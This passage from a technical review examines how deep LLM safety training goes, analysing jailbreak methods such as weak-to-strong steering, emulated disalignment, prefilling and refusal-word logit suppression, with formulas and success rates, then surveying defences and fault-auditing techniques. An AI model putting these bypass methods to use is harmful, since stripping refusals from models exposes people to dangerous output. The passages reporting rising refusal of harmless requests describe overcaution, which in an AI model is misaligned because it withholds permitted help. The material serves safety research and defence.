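Training can also deliberately move the decision to comply or refuse. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intention and state that decision before replying. Its position-by-position KL analysis showed that the training mostly affected this short assessment and decision. Even before training, a model forced to state that it would refuse gave a safe reply every time. The reply followed from a few earlier tokens, as the base models' responses followed from "I cannot".

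## What the attacks show about the depth of alignment

Zhao and colleagues conclude from their weak-to-strong jailbreaking attack, and from the divergence measurements behind it, that safety training often affects only the first tokens of a response. The measurements give that conclusion some support. The attack's success adds little, because the same arithmetic could also undo safety training that affected every token. The attack is better evidence that a safety-trained model still has the knowledge it refuses to share.

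### Three claims about shallowness

Researchers who call safety training shallow may mean that it changes few positions in a response, that it changes few tokens at each position, or that it leaves harmful knowledge in place.

Qi and colleagues' claim about depth refers to token positions in the answer. In the extreme case, training would block only the first token of a harmful answer, and the model would produce the rest for anyone who supplied that token.

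*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies 50 "safety tokens" in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5 7B and changes their logits at every step. Adding 5 to each logit, which multiplies a token's odds against any token outside the group by about 148, made the model clearly safer. Blocking the 50 tokens made it noticeably less safe. The paper concludes that safety relies on a small part of the vocabulary, since the model did not use other words to refuse. But if these are mostly refusal words, blocking them would stop a refusal no matter how complicated the processing that led to it.

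The claim about knowledge is independent of the other two. A model could refuse at every point in a response, even after hundreds of tokens of harmful text, and still contain all the information it withholds. Training could also erase a dangerous fact by changing the model's output only at the few tokens that state it, wherever they occur.

A model can also continue a harmful answer even though its internal state contains the information that the answer is harmful, so its output can look shallower than its internal processing. *Any-Depth Alignment* examined models' internal states every 25 tokens in responses of up to 500 tokens, each time inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The internal state at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response got longer, while the state at ordinary tokens gave a much weaker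 signal.

### The case for the inference

The attack suggests that alignment is shallow, because a pair of 7B models, or even of 1.3B models, was enough to overcome most of a 70B model's refusals. If safety training had changed the large model in ways that depended on its greater knowledge, small models should not have been able to counteract those changes.

The small models also differ mainly at the start of an answer, so the correction should have most of its effect there and leave the large model to continue from its own knowledge. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as an automated form of prefilling, in which an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer. With the small unsafe model, the attacker does not have to write a suitable opening for each request.

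Supplying only the opening of an answer works less well than steering the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which forcing Llama 2 to begin with "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful responses to only 57% of requests, even when supplied with 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Steering succeeded 99% of the time on the larger Llama 2 models. Part of this gap may come from the lenient phrase test that Zhao and colleagues used and from differences between the requests. But if safety training affected only the opening, 40 harmful tokens should have bypassed nearly all of it. Steering continues after the opening, so it may also overcome the resistance that remains there.

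The maths experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because some responses to the hardest problems still ended in refusals when steering stopped after 40 tokens. In that model, at least, the training to refuse still had an effect later in the response.

This experiment supports the claim about knowledge more strongly, since the large model kept its mathematical ability after the refusal training. The evidence that it kept harmful knowledge is weaker, because amplification could explain part of the modest rise in harm scores.

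Emulated disalignment provides no evidence about what the aligned model still knows, because it samples from the base model and uses the aligned model only to determine which outputs to favour or avoid. If safety training had erased every dangerous fact from the aligned model, the base model would still contain those facts. The attack would make them even more likely to appear, since the aligned model would assign them low probability.

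### Why the attacks do not require shallow training

Let $r_{\text{large}}$ be the amount by which safety training changed the large model's log-probability for a token at some position. Let $r_{\text{small}}$ be the small safe model's log-probability for that token minus the small unsafe model's. Weak-to-strong steering then gives

$$\log \tilde{P} = \log P^{\text{large unaligned}} + r_{\text{large}} - \alpha\, r_{\text{small}} + \text{constant}$$

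If the small pair's difference equals the change that safety training made to the large model, and $\alpha = 1$, the two cancel. This recovers the large model from before safety training at every position, however many positions the training changed. The attack therefore depends on how closely the two match.

Suppose an unaligned model is nine times as likely to comply with a harmful request as to refuse. It faces this choice at the first token and at several later points where it could still stop. Safety training multiplies the odds of refusing by 50, either at the first token only (shallow) or at every such point (deep). These are the probabilities of harmful text after steering at $\alpha = 1$:

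| Large model's training | Small pair's difference | At the first token | At each later point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Shallow | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Deep | Deep | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Deep | Shallow | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Shallow | Deep | 0.90 | 0.998 |

The attack fails only when the large model's safety training goes deeper than the difference between the small safe and unsafe models. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the large and small safe models were both Llama 2 Chat models, which Meta trained with similar methods, so their safety training probably had a similar depth. The attack's success therefore doesn't show whether that training was shallow or deep.

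Successful steering is still some evidence that alignment is shallow, because a real pair of small models never matches the large model exactly. The resulting imperfect correction has more chances to fail if the large model was trained to refuse at many points in a response. If steering left a 5% chance of refusal at each point, it would succeed 95% of the time with one point but only 36% of the time with 20. A success rate of 99% could therefore mean that there are few such points, or that $\alpha = 1.5$ overcorrects by enough to compensate for the errors.

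The same addition also transfers changes that go beyond style and beyond the opening of a response. Proxy-tuning passed on most of the benefit of fine-tuning on maths problems. Liu and colleagues also used the difference between small Llama 2 models to supply GPT-3.5 with new facts, which made its answers about recent events more accurate, even though its interface showed only the five most likely tokens.

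For emulated disalignment, a larger difference between the aligned and base models is an advantage, up to a point. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report measurements of what deeper training could add. They took three models that no longer refused requests and retrained them for safety with direct preference optimisation. They trained one version of each model on the examples in random order and another in three stages, from easy to hard.

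They then took 200 unsafe responses and, at each token, subtracted the aligned model's log-probability from the unaligned model's. Between positions 20 and 100, the average difference was 3.3 after ordinary training and 9.0 after staged training. Emulated disalignment multiplies this difference by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, a difference of 3.3 multiplies a token's weight by 2.7, and one of 9.0 multiplies it by 15. Staged training, the deeper of the two, would therefore make the attack stronger, at least until nonsense tokens took over. So the attack's success is not evidence that safety training changes the model only slightly.

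Even the ordinary training was not especially shallow by this measure. A difference of 3.3 means that, well after the opening, the unaligned model typically gave each unsafe token about 27 times the probability that the aligned model did. The difference might be smaller on other harmful text, though, because these responses came from the same dataset as the training examples.

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking succeeded less than half as often with a small base model as the guide as it did with one fine-tuned to comply. If the attack worked only by cancelling safety training, the base model should have been nearly as good a guide. Part of the attack's success therefore probably comes from what the fine-tuned guide learned about complying, although some of the gap could also be because base models aren't trained to answer questions.

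### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim about knowledge is close to a broader idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (2023) introduced this hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, the researchers assembled 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses in the uniform style of a helpful assistant.

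Lin and colleagues' finding that chat training mostly changed stylistic tokens fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, as does Mitchell and colleagues' finding that larger-scale pretraining mainly improves factual accuracy. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a safety version, the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, which attributes safety gains to small changes in the directions of a model's decisions. Neither version requires the changes to come early in a response, so the hypothesis could be true even if safety training also affected much later tokens.

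Critics argue that fine-tuning does more than change style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) examined models fine-tuned on maths and multi-step questions. Improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but models with further training were also better at absorbing and using facts newer than their pretraining data. The paper adds that comparisons by a language-model judge, like those in *LIMA*, can favour a chatbot-like answer to a maths question even when the model that wrote it is poor at maths.

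Liu and colleagues suggest that steering a model may preserve knowledge that fine-tuning its weights sometimes damages. On TruthfulQA, their steered 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the real chat model, and was only one percentage point less informative.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which converts the internal state into logits, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever that layer could learn. The table gives the results in percent.

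| Test | 7B base | 7B with new last layer | 7B Chat | 13B base | 13B with new last layer | 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: harmful responses | 66 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| ToxiGen: toxic responses | 77 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM: maths accuracy | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 34 | 66 | 68 | 23 | 55 | 71 |

The new layer reproduced all the measured safety but only part of the improvement in maths. It also removed nearly all the divergence from the chat model over about the first ten tokens, but less of it later. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial, especially for safety, but that reasoning and the use of context require deeper changes. A related correction learned from the 7B models eliminated harmful responses from the 13B base model. This resembles steering in that a small model's safety training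 changed a larger model's behaviour.

The safety test was easy. The AdvBench requests included no jailbreak, and the new layer had been trained on the chat model's responses to 421 requests from the same set. Both models scored zero, so the test can't show whether the chat model's safety would hold up better under attack.

Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with the length of a computer program. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

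$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training data or added weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

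Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that works, but any working program sets an upper limit on it. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised a 32B base model, Olmo 3, to 72.2% on grade-school maths. The three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these results to answer the critics. A short program can perform well even if the best possible performance takes far more information, so continued gains from more training data don't refute the hypothesis. They also see no reason to count only changes to the last layer as superficial. When they trained just that layer for maths, the programs were neither short nor accurate. Their answer makes the hypothesis easier to test but weaker, since it no longer includes the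 claim that alignment adds nothing important.

They did not test safety, but they suggest using the measure to judge how much an open-weight release helps with a dangerous task. By this measure, fine-tuning attacks are more direct evidence about the depth of alignment than steering is. A program that fine-tunes a target on 100 harmful examples contains little more than the examples. A program for weak-to-strong steering with two 7B guides must include about 28 gigabytes of guide weights, unless the guides are treated as given, like the target.

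### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A direct test would compare two versions of one large model that refuse equally often at the first token, only one of which has safety training that continues deep into the response. Researchers could run weak-to-strong jailbreaking on both versions with two small pairs, one whose safe model had ordinary training and one whose safe model had deeper training. If depth protects the large model, the attack should do worse on the deeper version with either pair. If only the match between the small safe model's training and the large model's matters, the deeper pair should make the attack effective again on the deeper version. Emulated disalignment should produce more harmful text from the deeper version, at least at low strength.

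No published experiment appears to have tested a more deeply aligned model against either of the two attacks that combine models. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on refusals that follow harmful text, the success rate of prefilling fell below 5%, but they did not test either of these two attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested five other attacks on their more deeply trained models.

Kumar and colleagues already have most of the models that such a test needs, because they trained Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B with both staged and ordinary training. But staged training made unsafe tokens less likely at almost every position, including the opening, so it changed the strength of safety training as well as its depth. At 8B, it reduced harmful responses by 29 percentage points more than ordinary training did, but at 1.7B the difference was only 1.6 points. A 1.7B pair might therefore fail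 to reproduce the change in the 8B model.

The closest existing results leave the question open. Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of safety training rather than its depth. Lu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b resisted the original weak-to-strong formula, but this resistance could be due to deeper training, stronger training or a poor match with the guides.

Researchers could also run two simpler experiments. The first is to stop the steering after 5, 10, 20 or more tokens and see when the success rate levels off, using models with ordinary safety training rather than one trained to refuse maths. The second is to steer Llama 2 70B Chat with the difference between Alpaca and its safer version, Beaver. This would come closer to isolating the effect of safety training than using a base model or a guide fine-tuned to comply.

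## Defences and protective uses of the same arithmetic

Developers who release a model's weights cannot control how people turn its scores into text, so most of the defences below change the model's training. Zhao and colleagues tried one against their own attack, and it barely reduced the success rate. Nobody appears to have tested the others against weak-to-strong jailbreaking or emulated disalignment, so the evidence for them is indirect. The same arithmetic can also protect people when a provider controls decoding, and help developers find rare faults in a model.

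### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Gradient ascent adjusts a model's weights to make the training text less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues took 100 gradient ascent steps on Llama 2 13B Chat, using 200 harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

Success rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points for attacks that vary the sampling settings, but by only 5 to 10 points for weak-to-strong jailbreaking, from about 99% to 90% or a little more. The paper's introduction gives a single figure of 20% for the reduction, at least twice the measured effect on the paper's own attack.

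The defence did little harm to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on grade-school maths, tested with one worked example in the prompt, fell from 32.2% to 31.5%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 0.04, which Zhao and colleagues consider negligible, though it would be four percentage points if their scale runs from 0 to 1.

The earlier worked example suggests why the defence achieved so little. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to refuse as to comply, and at $\alpha = 1.5$ the small pair multiplied the odds of complying by about 940. If gradient ascent had raised the large model's odds of refusing tenfold, to 225 to 1, the steered model would still be about four times as likely to comply as to refuse. An attacker who raised $\alpha$ to 2 would multiply the large model's odds of complying by 9,216 instead, bringing them to about 41 to 1, almost the same as the steered odds before the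 defence.

More steps might help, but gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training slows down as the training text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent makes the text less probable, so the training signal stays close to its maximum and the weights keep changing, which could eventually damage the model. The method also doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer.

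### Training the model to recover

Qi and colleagues' recovery examples do specify a replacement. Each one consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that the model should write next. Training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term covers harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, so that the model keeps answering them as before.

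Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat this way with 256 harmful examples. The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens of harmful answers, and three kinds of attack became less successful. These are the success rates in percent:

| Attack | Requests | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised prompt suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
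| Optimised prompt suffix | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model remained about as capable on tests of knowledge, maths and programming, and its win rate on open-ended instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The tests that supplied opening tokens used at most 40, well within the 100 the model had trained on, so they don't show how it responds to longer openings. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed its refusals.

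The closest test against an attack on the logits is in *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025). The attack forces the response to start with a compliant phrase and at every step lowers the logits of words typical of refusals. It uses no small models. On AdvBench, with a language model judging the responses, the attack succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original Llama 2 7B Chat and 59.4% after Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

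Recovery training helped, but much less than it did against attacks that supply the opening of a response. Rachidy and colleagues explain that an attacker who changes the logits at every step can suppress a refusal in the middle of a response as easily as one at the start. Weak-to-strong steering also acts at every step, so recovery training has the same limitation against it.

### Deflecting instead of refusing

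Rachidy and colleagues propose training the model to answer a related harmless question instead of a harmful one. Asked how to steal from a museum, for example, it would describe how museums protect their collections. They wrote a harmless version of each of 100 harmful requests and combined each with 34 agreeable openings, giving 3,400 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair start with the same opening, but the preferred one answers the harmless version and the rejected one answers the harmful request.

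After this training, the attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 34.9% of the time. Its success rate fell from 89.3% to 8.5% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 94.7% to 13.1% on Mistral 7B. The models still refused most harmful requests without the attack, and their scores on four small tests of general ability hardly changed.

The result depends heavily on the training method. When the team trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time. Contrastive preference optimisation, the method that worked, also rewards the model directly for giving the preferred answer a high probability. Direct preference optimisation rewards only the gap in probability between the two answers, measured relative to the starting model.

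Deflection works against this attack partly because the attack suppresses a fixed list of words, and a deflecting answer can be written without them. Weak-to-strong steering instead favours any text to which the unsafe guide gives a higher probability than the small safe model does, so it could favour the harmful answer over the harmless one.

The outcome would probably depend on the two small models. If the small safe model had learned only to refuse, the two might differ too little after an agreeable opening to overcome the large model's deflection. If it had also learned to deflect, the difference between them would correct for that deflection. A developer who trained a whole family of models to deflect could therefore make the attack easier than one who trained only the largest.

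### Safety training that reaches further into the response

Two methods from late 2026 change the model's probabilities over a longer stretch of the response. Ma and colleagues' models assess a request and make a decision before replying. Each training conversation is already labelled harmful or harmless, so Ma and colleagues could use a simple reward. The reward is 1 if the model's final decision matches the label and the model then writes a reply, and 0 otherwise.

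With this reward, the average share of safe responses to attacks spread over several messages rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The refusal rate on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

The divergence between the trained and untrained models peaked around where a decision would normally appear and then faded. The team took that position from other responses. This is a weakness, because they compared the models on text by the base model, which replied directly and wrote no assessment or decision.

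The experiments in which Ma and colleagues overwrote parts of the response are more informative. When they forced the models to write that they would comply, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones stayed far safer. The training had therefore affected the reply as well as the decision. They then forced a decision to refuse and followed it with the opening of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model resisted short openings but became less safe as they grew longer, while the trained Qwen model soon did little better than the untrained one. The defence was designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, which excludes anyone who can change the output probabilities.

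Sun and colleagues trained reasoning models to both identify harmful intent in their reasoning and refuse in their answers. After a warm-up on 100 examples, they used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful alternatives.

To protect the model's reasoning ability, they also trained it on maths, programming and other problems. If the gradient for safety $g_s$ conflicts with the gradient for reasoning $g_r$, they remove the conflicting part:

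$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

In a model with only two weights, let $g_s = (2, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$. Their dot product is −1, so the formula gives $(2, 0)$. The safety update still changes the first weight but no longer changes the second, which would have made reasoning worse.

For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average of several safety scores rose from 44.0 to 92.8 out of 100, and accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems stayed at about 93%. A model trained with extra harmless requests wrongly refused 22.3% of harmless requests in tests, compared with 47.7% for a model trained without them and 4.7% for the original model. The defence worked in an average of 97.3% of cases against three automated attacks, but all three work through the prompt.

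The divergence from the original model stayed high on harmful requests, throughout the reasoning and the answer, and low on ordinary ones. This is good for normal use, but it could also help emulated disalignment, which seems to work best on pairs of models that differ in little besides safety, such as Alpaca and Beaver.

### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also tried to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens most, so they weakened the training signal wherever the new model had already moved far from the aligned one. The signal for each token in the training text is multiplied by

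$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{P^{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{P^{\text{new}}(y_t)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and $\beta_t$ sets how quickly it falls. The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as under the aligned model, its weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore keep learning from most of the text but soon stops learning new opening tokens.

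Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat to 88.9%, compared with 4.6% with the weights. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. On a summarisation task, harmless fine-tuning worked almost as well with the weights as without them. On maths problems, it raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 37.4% with the weights, compared with 41.7% without them.

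This suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and so controls how the training works. It wouldn't stop an attacker from using ordinary fine-tuning on their own computer to prepare an unsafe guide. Other safeguards aim to make released weights resist fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found in May 2026 that these safeguards fail against simpler attacks.

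### Removing dangerous material before training

The defences described so far leave the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead tests filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model learns less of it. The researchers trained models with no filter and with filters of several strengths, then measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

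Filtering in several stages generally damaged general knowledge less than filtering in one, but it lowered WMDP-Bio scores slightly less. The version that best resisted tampering combined strong filtering with two kinds of safety training, so later training was still useful.

Steering changes how likely a model is to write information it has learned, but it can't supply facts that none of the models has learned. Suppose a dangerous procedure involves ten choices among four options each, and every model assigns the four equal probability. All the ratios are then 1, and the steered model gets the whole procedure right about once in a million attempts.

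The result is similar if the small models know the procedure but the large one doesn't. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the safe and unsafe guides usually have the same knowledge, so that knowledge largely cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities once an answer is under way. Steering can supply new facts if only one of the small models knows them, as Liu and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5, but an attacker who has a small model that knows the facts could ask it directly.

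Filtering would similarly limit emulated disalignment, provided that the base model was also trained on the filtered data. However, much of the harm Zhou and colleagues measured was abuse rather than expert knowledge, and a model can produce insults without having been trained on dangerous facts. Filtering also can't help with models that are already public, or with dangerous text that a user adds to the prompt.

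### Steering towards refusal

A provider can use the steering formula to make a model safer without changing its weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, do this with one model and two system prompts. The first prompt encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, and the second encourages it to answer everything. If $u^S$ and $u^A$ are the logits under the two prompts, the method uses $u^S - a\,u^A$. This is ordinary steering in a different form:

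$$u^S - a\,u^A = (1-a)\left[u^S + \frac{a}{1-a}\,(u^S - u^A)\right]$$

The team set $a$ to 0.5, which gives a steering strength of 1. The factor of $1-a$ only changes the temperature, which had no effect in their tests because they always chose the most likely token.

Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.6 under the safe prompt and 0.1 under the harmful one, and otherwise complies. Squaring the safe-prompt probabilities and dividing by the harmful-prompt ones gives weights of 3.6 for refusing and 0.18 for complying, so the steered model is about 95% likely to refuse. Emulated disalignment at a strength of 1 uses the same formula, but squares the base model's probabilities and divides by the aligned model's.

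The team optimised both prompts as lists of numbers instead of writing them in words. This took less than three minutes per model and used 600 responses to 200 instructions. An earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (a different Zhao from the one who wrote about weak-to-strong jailbreaking), reports that an average of 92.4% of responses were harmless with this method, compared with 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt, across seven models and five sets of harmful requests.

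Most of this gain came from models with little safety training. A version of Llama 2 7B with no safety training improved from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Vicuna 13B, which already refused most requests, improved from 92.2% to 97.2%. A simpler method, which subtracts the model's logits without any system prompt, reached an average of 85.4%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require optimised prompts.

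The method also helped against two jailbreak prompts. On Mistral 7B, the share of harmless responses rose from 21% to 75% for one and from 44% to 96% for the other. General performance changed little on average, although the team checked it on only three models, with 100 instructions from each of two tests. The method requires two passes through the network for each token instead of one.

Safety first rose with $a$ and then fell, so too much steering made the results worse, as it did with emulated disalignment. The rearranged formula helps explain this. The steering strength $a/(1-a)$ grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1, so a small increase in $a$ near 1 can have a large effect.

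A method published in the *Findings of ACL* in 2025 also uses a small aligned model to protect a large one. The small model drafts the opening of the response, and the large model continues it. The method relies on models' tendency to continue whatever kind of response has begun, which weak-to-strong jailbreaking also exploits.

### Why decoding-time protection depends on who runs the model

A hosted service can enforce these protections because the provider's computers calculate the logits, apply the correction and choose each token.

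Someone running a downloaded model performs every one of those steps, so they can leave out the protection. If the developer's software changes the logits from $u$ to $u + \alpha d$, the user can read $u$ before the change and draw the next token from that instead. They can also skip a small model that drafts the opening, or filters that check the finished response.

A developer could train the model to produce the corrected probabilities itself, so that the protection is part of its weights. But the result is another aligned model, whose logits the attacker can still read and steer.

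Using the steering formula defensively may also help attackers. The prompt that encourages the model to answer everything is itself a jailbreak, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The provider therefore has to keep it secret, and a developer who released it with an open-weight model would give attackers a ready-made tool.

### Amplifying differences to find rare faults

Developers can look for faults before they release a model, even if they can't control its later users. Fine-tuning can teach a model unwanted behaviour that appears too rarely for ordinary testing to find. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a test of 2,000 responses has an 18% chance of finding at least one example.

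An auditor who has a model from both before and after fine-tuning can exaggerate what the fine-tuning changed. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token, and fine-tuning raised that token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. Applying the same change again multiplies the token's odds by another 100, so it appears in about 1% of responses. A test of 2,000 responses should then find about 20 examples, which the auditor can study.

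The direction depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goodfire's researchers exaggerated fine-tuning to bring out its side effects. Reichherzer and colleagues reversed it to find failures that fine-tuning had made rarer but not eliminated. Their formula sets the direction with a single number, where −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Values below −1 exaggerate the fine-tuning, and values above 0 reverse it.

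Amplified responses show that a model can produce a fault and what the fault looks like, but not how often it occurs in normal use. In the example above, amplification makes the behaviour 100 times as frequent. With real models, the auditor doesn't know this factor in advance, because a fault usually depends on many tokens and the amplification affects all of them.

Some behaviours are too unlikely to bring out this way. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that when the relevant tokens have very low probabilities, the strength needed to sample them may make the model's text incoherent. Suppose fine-tuning made a relevant token ten times as likely, but its probability is still only one in a billion. Raising its weight to 0.1 would require a strength of 8. At that strength, an irrelevant token with a probability of one in 10,000, which fine-tuning made five times as likely, would have a weight of about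 39, so the model would sample it far more often than the relevant one.
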